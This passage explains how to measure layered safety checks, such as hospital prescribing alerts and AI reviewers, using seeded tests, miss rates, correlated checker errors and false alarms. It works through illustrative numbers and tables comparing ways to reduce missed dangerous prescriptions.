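The database never missed a dangerous interaction in its own test, but the average hospital system missed 22% of them, probably mainly because hospitals choose which warnings to switch on, partly to spare staff from too many alerts. In a later version of the test, 16 hospitals in one group that used the same record system and database scored between 26% and 89%. Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for prescribing in the same way at least once a year, because local data and updates can change how they perform.

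A seeded test can reveal such faults and count joint failures without assuming independence. It can also show which hazards no part catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), for example, seven of 100 errors planted in scientific papers escaped every AI reviewer, and all the reviewers struggled to notice omissions.

A miss rate measured with seeded hazards applies only to hazards of the same kinds, in the same proportions. Suppose a pipeline misses 2% of hazards in typed records and 30% of those in scanned letters. A test with equal numbers of both gives a miss rate of 16%. If only 5% of real hazards are in scanned letters, the miss rate in real use is 3.4%. The tester should therefore report the miss rate for each kind separately and weight the rates by how common each kind is in a sample of real cases.

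Seeded patients' records can also be more accurate than real ones. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in their records, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus may not appear. A test patient whose record correctly lists her pregnancy would not reveal this problem. To find it, the hospital has to compare real records with another source, such as the patients themselves.

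The scoring can also introduce errors. In six of the 120 pairs of designs that Mahmud first collected, the supposedly faulty version had no real fault, and these pairs accounted for half of the apparent misses. A reviewer can also flag a faulty case for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41%. A hospital should count a catch only if the warning names the hazard, since a pharmacist might dismiss a warning about the wrong drug.

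The test also needs harmless cases to measure false alarms, and someone has to check whether unexpected warnings are correct. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it identified a real mistake already in the document.

### The hospital example in numbers

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose the hospital processes 100,000 prescriptions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Each of the four stages loses 2% of the hazards that reach it, so together they lose 1,000 × (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 78. A checker that catches 80% of these leaves 15.5. (The fractions are averages over many batches of this size.)

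The checker also objects to 3% of the 99,000 harmless prescriptions, which makes 2,970 false alarms. The hospital now adds a second checker with the same error rates and blocks a prescription if either checker objects. The effect depends on how far their errors overlap. For simplicity, the table uses the same correlation for misses and false alarms:

| Checkers | Lost hazards that every checker misses | Hazards left | False alarms |
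|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 15.5 | 2,970 |
| Two, independent errors | 4% | 3.1 | 5,851 |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 12% | 9.3 | 4,410 |
| Two, identical errors | 20% | 15.5 | 2,970 |

The checkers' misses may overlap more or less than their false alarms do. If the checkers miss exactly the same hazards but raise false alarms independently, the second one adds 2,881 false alarms and catches no further hazards.

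So far, we have assumed that the checkers can see every hazard. Now suppose that in 1% of the 1,000 dangerous cases, the record doesn't mention the other drug. Checking the record can't reveal these ten hazards, however many checkers the hospital adds. The stages lose about 77 of the other 990 hazards, and one checker misses 15.4 of those, so 25.4 hazards get through in total.

The hospital could respond in four ways. First, it could halve every stage's miss rate to 1%. Second, it could add a similar checker whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's. Third, it could add a checker that uses a different source, such as a pharmacy's list of the medicines it has supplied. This checker has the same error rates, but its errors are independent and its source includes the missing drug. Fourth, it could repair the record so that the ten hidden hazards become ordinary ones.

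| Change | Lost by the four stages | Hidden by the record | Left after all checks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 10 | 25.4 | 2,970 |
| Halve every stage's miss rate | 39.0 | 10 | 17.8 | 2,970 |
| Add a similar checker | 76.9 | 10 | 19.2 | 4,410 |
| Add a checker with a different source | 76.9 | 10 | 5.1 | 5,851 |
| Repair the record | 77.6 | 0 | 15.5 | 2,970 |

The checker with a different source prevents the most misses because it catches eight of the ten hidden hazards and most of those that the first checker missed. It adds about 142 false alarms for each extra hazard it catches, compared with about 234 for the similar checker and none for repairing the record. It prevents 10.5 more misses than the repair but adds 2,881 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 276 times as bad as a false alarm. This ignores the cost of making each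 change.

### When a different choice is better

The ranking depends on the assumptions. This table gives the number of hazards left after all checks when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | No change | Halve stage misses | Similar checker | Different source | Repair the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25.4 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 15.5 |
| Similar checkers err independently | 25.4 | 17.8 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 15.5 |
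| Similar checkers make identical errors | 25.4 | 17.8 | 25.4 | 5.1 | 15.5 |
| No drugs missing from the record | 15.5 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Drug missing in 10% of dangerous cases | 114.0 | 107.1 | 108.4 | 22.8 | 15.5 |
| Every checker catches only 44% of visible hazards | 53.0 | 31.8 | 43.6 | 29.7 | 43.5 |

A similar checker is better than halving the stages' miss rates if the error correlation is below about 0.38, and better than repairing the record if it is below about 0.20. The hospital therefore has to measure the correlation before choosing between these options.

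The share of incomplete records matters even more. If the drug is missing from the record in more than about 0.8% of dangerous cases, repairing the records prevents more misses than halving the stages' miss rates. Above about 6%, repairing them also prevents more misses than adding the new source, because the new checker overlooks a fifth of the hidden hazards. At 10%, better stages and a similar checker make almost no difference.

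The last row shows what could happen if the 80% catch rate was measured on planted errors. In Venkat and Anjali's study, the system withheld most of the planted errors but only about 44% of the real ones. With checkers that weak, the new source would prevent only about two more misses than halving the stages' miss rates, and it would add 2,881 false alarms, so improving the stages would usually be the better choice.

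The new source does not have to be as accurate as the first checker. Under the original assumptions, it could miss up to about 61% of hazards and still prevent more misses than repairing the record, as long as its errors were independent. If it missed the same hazards as the first checker wherever the record was complete, 17.4 hazards would get through, and repairing the record would be better.

Two other weaknesses could cancel the gain. If the software that blocks prescriptions failed to act on 1% of objections, about ten more hazards would get through, three times the number that both checkers miss on complete records. Staff might also react to the extra false alarms by dismissing more warnings. If they dismissed an extra 2% of all genuine warnings, including those from the first four stages, the new source would not reduce the total number of misses.

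A seeded test could confirm the largest differences in the comparison of the four changes. With 1,000 seeded hazards in the same proportions as real ones, the hospital should see about 25 misses before any change and about 5 with the new source. The test could not reliably distinguish halving the stages' miss rates from adding a similar checker, because the expected counts are 18 and 19 and chance typically shifts each by about four.
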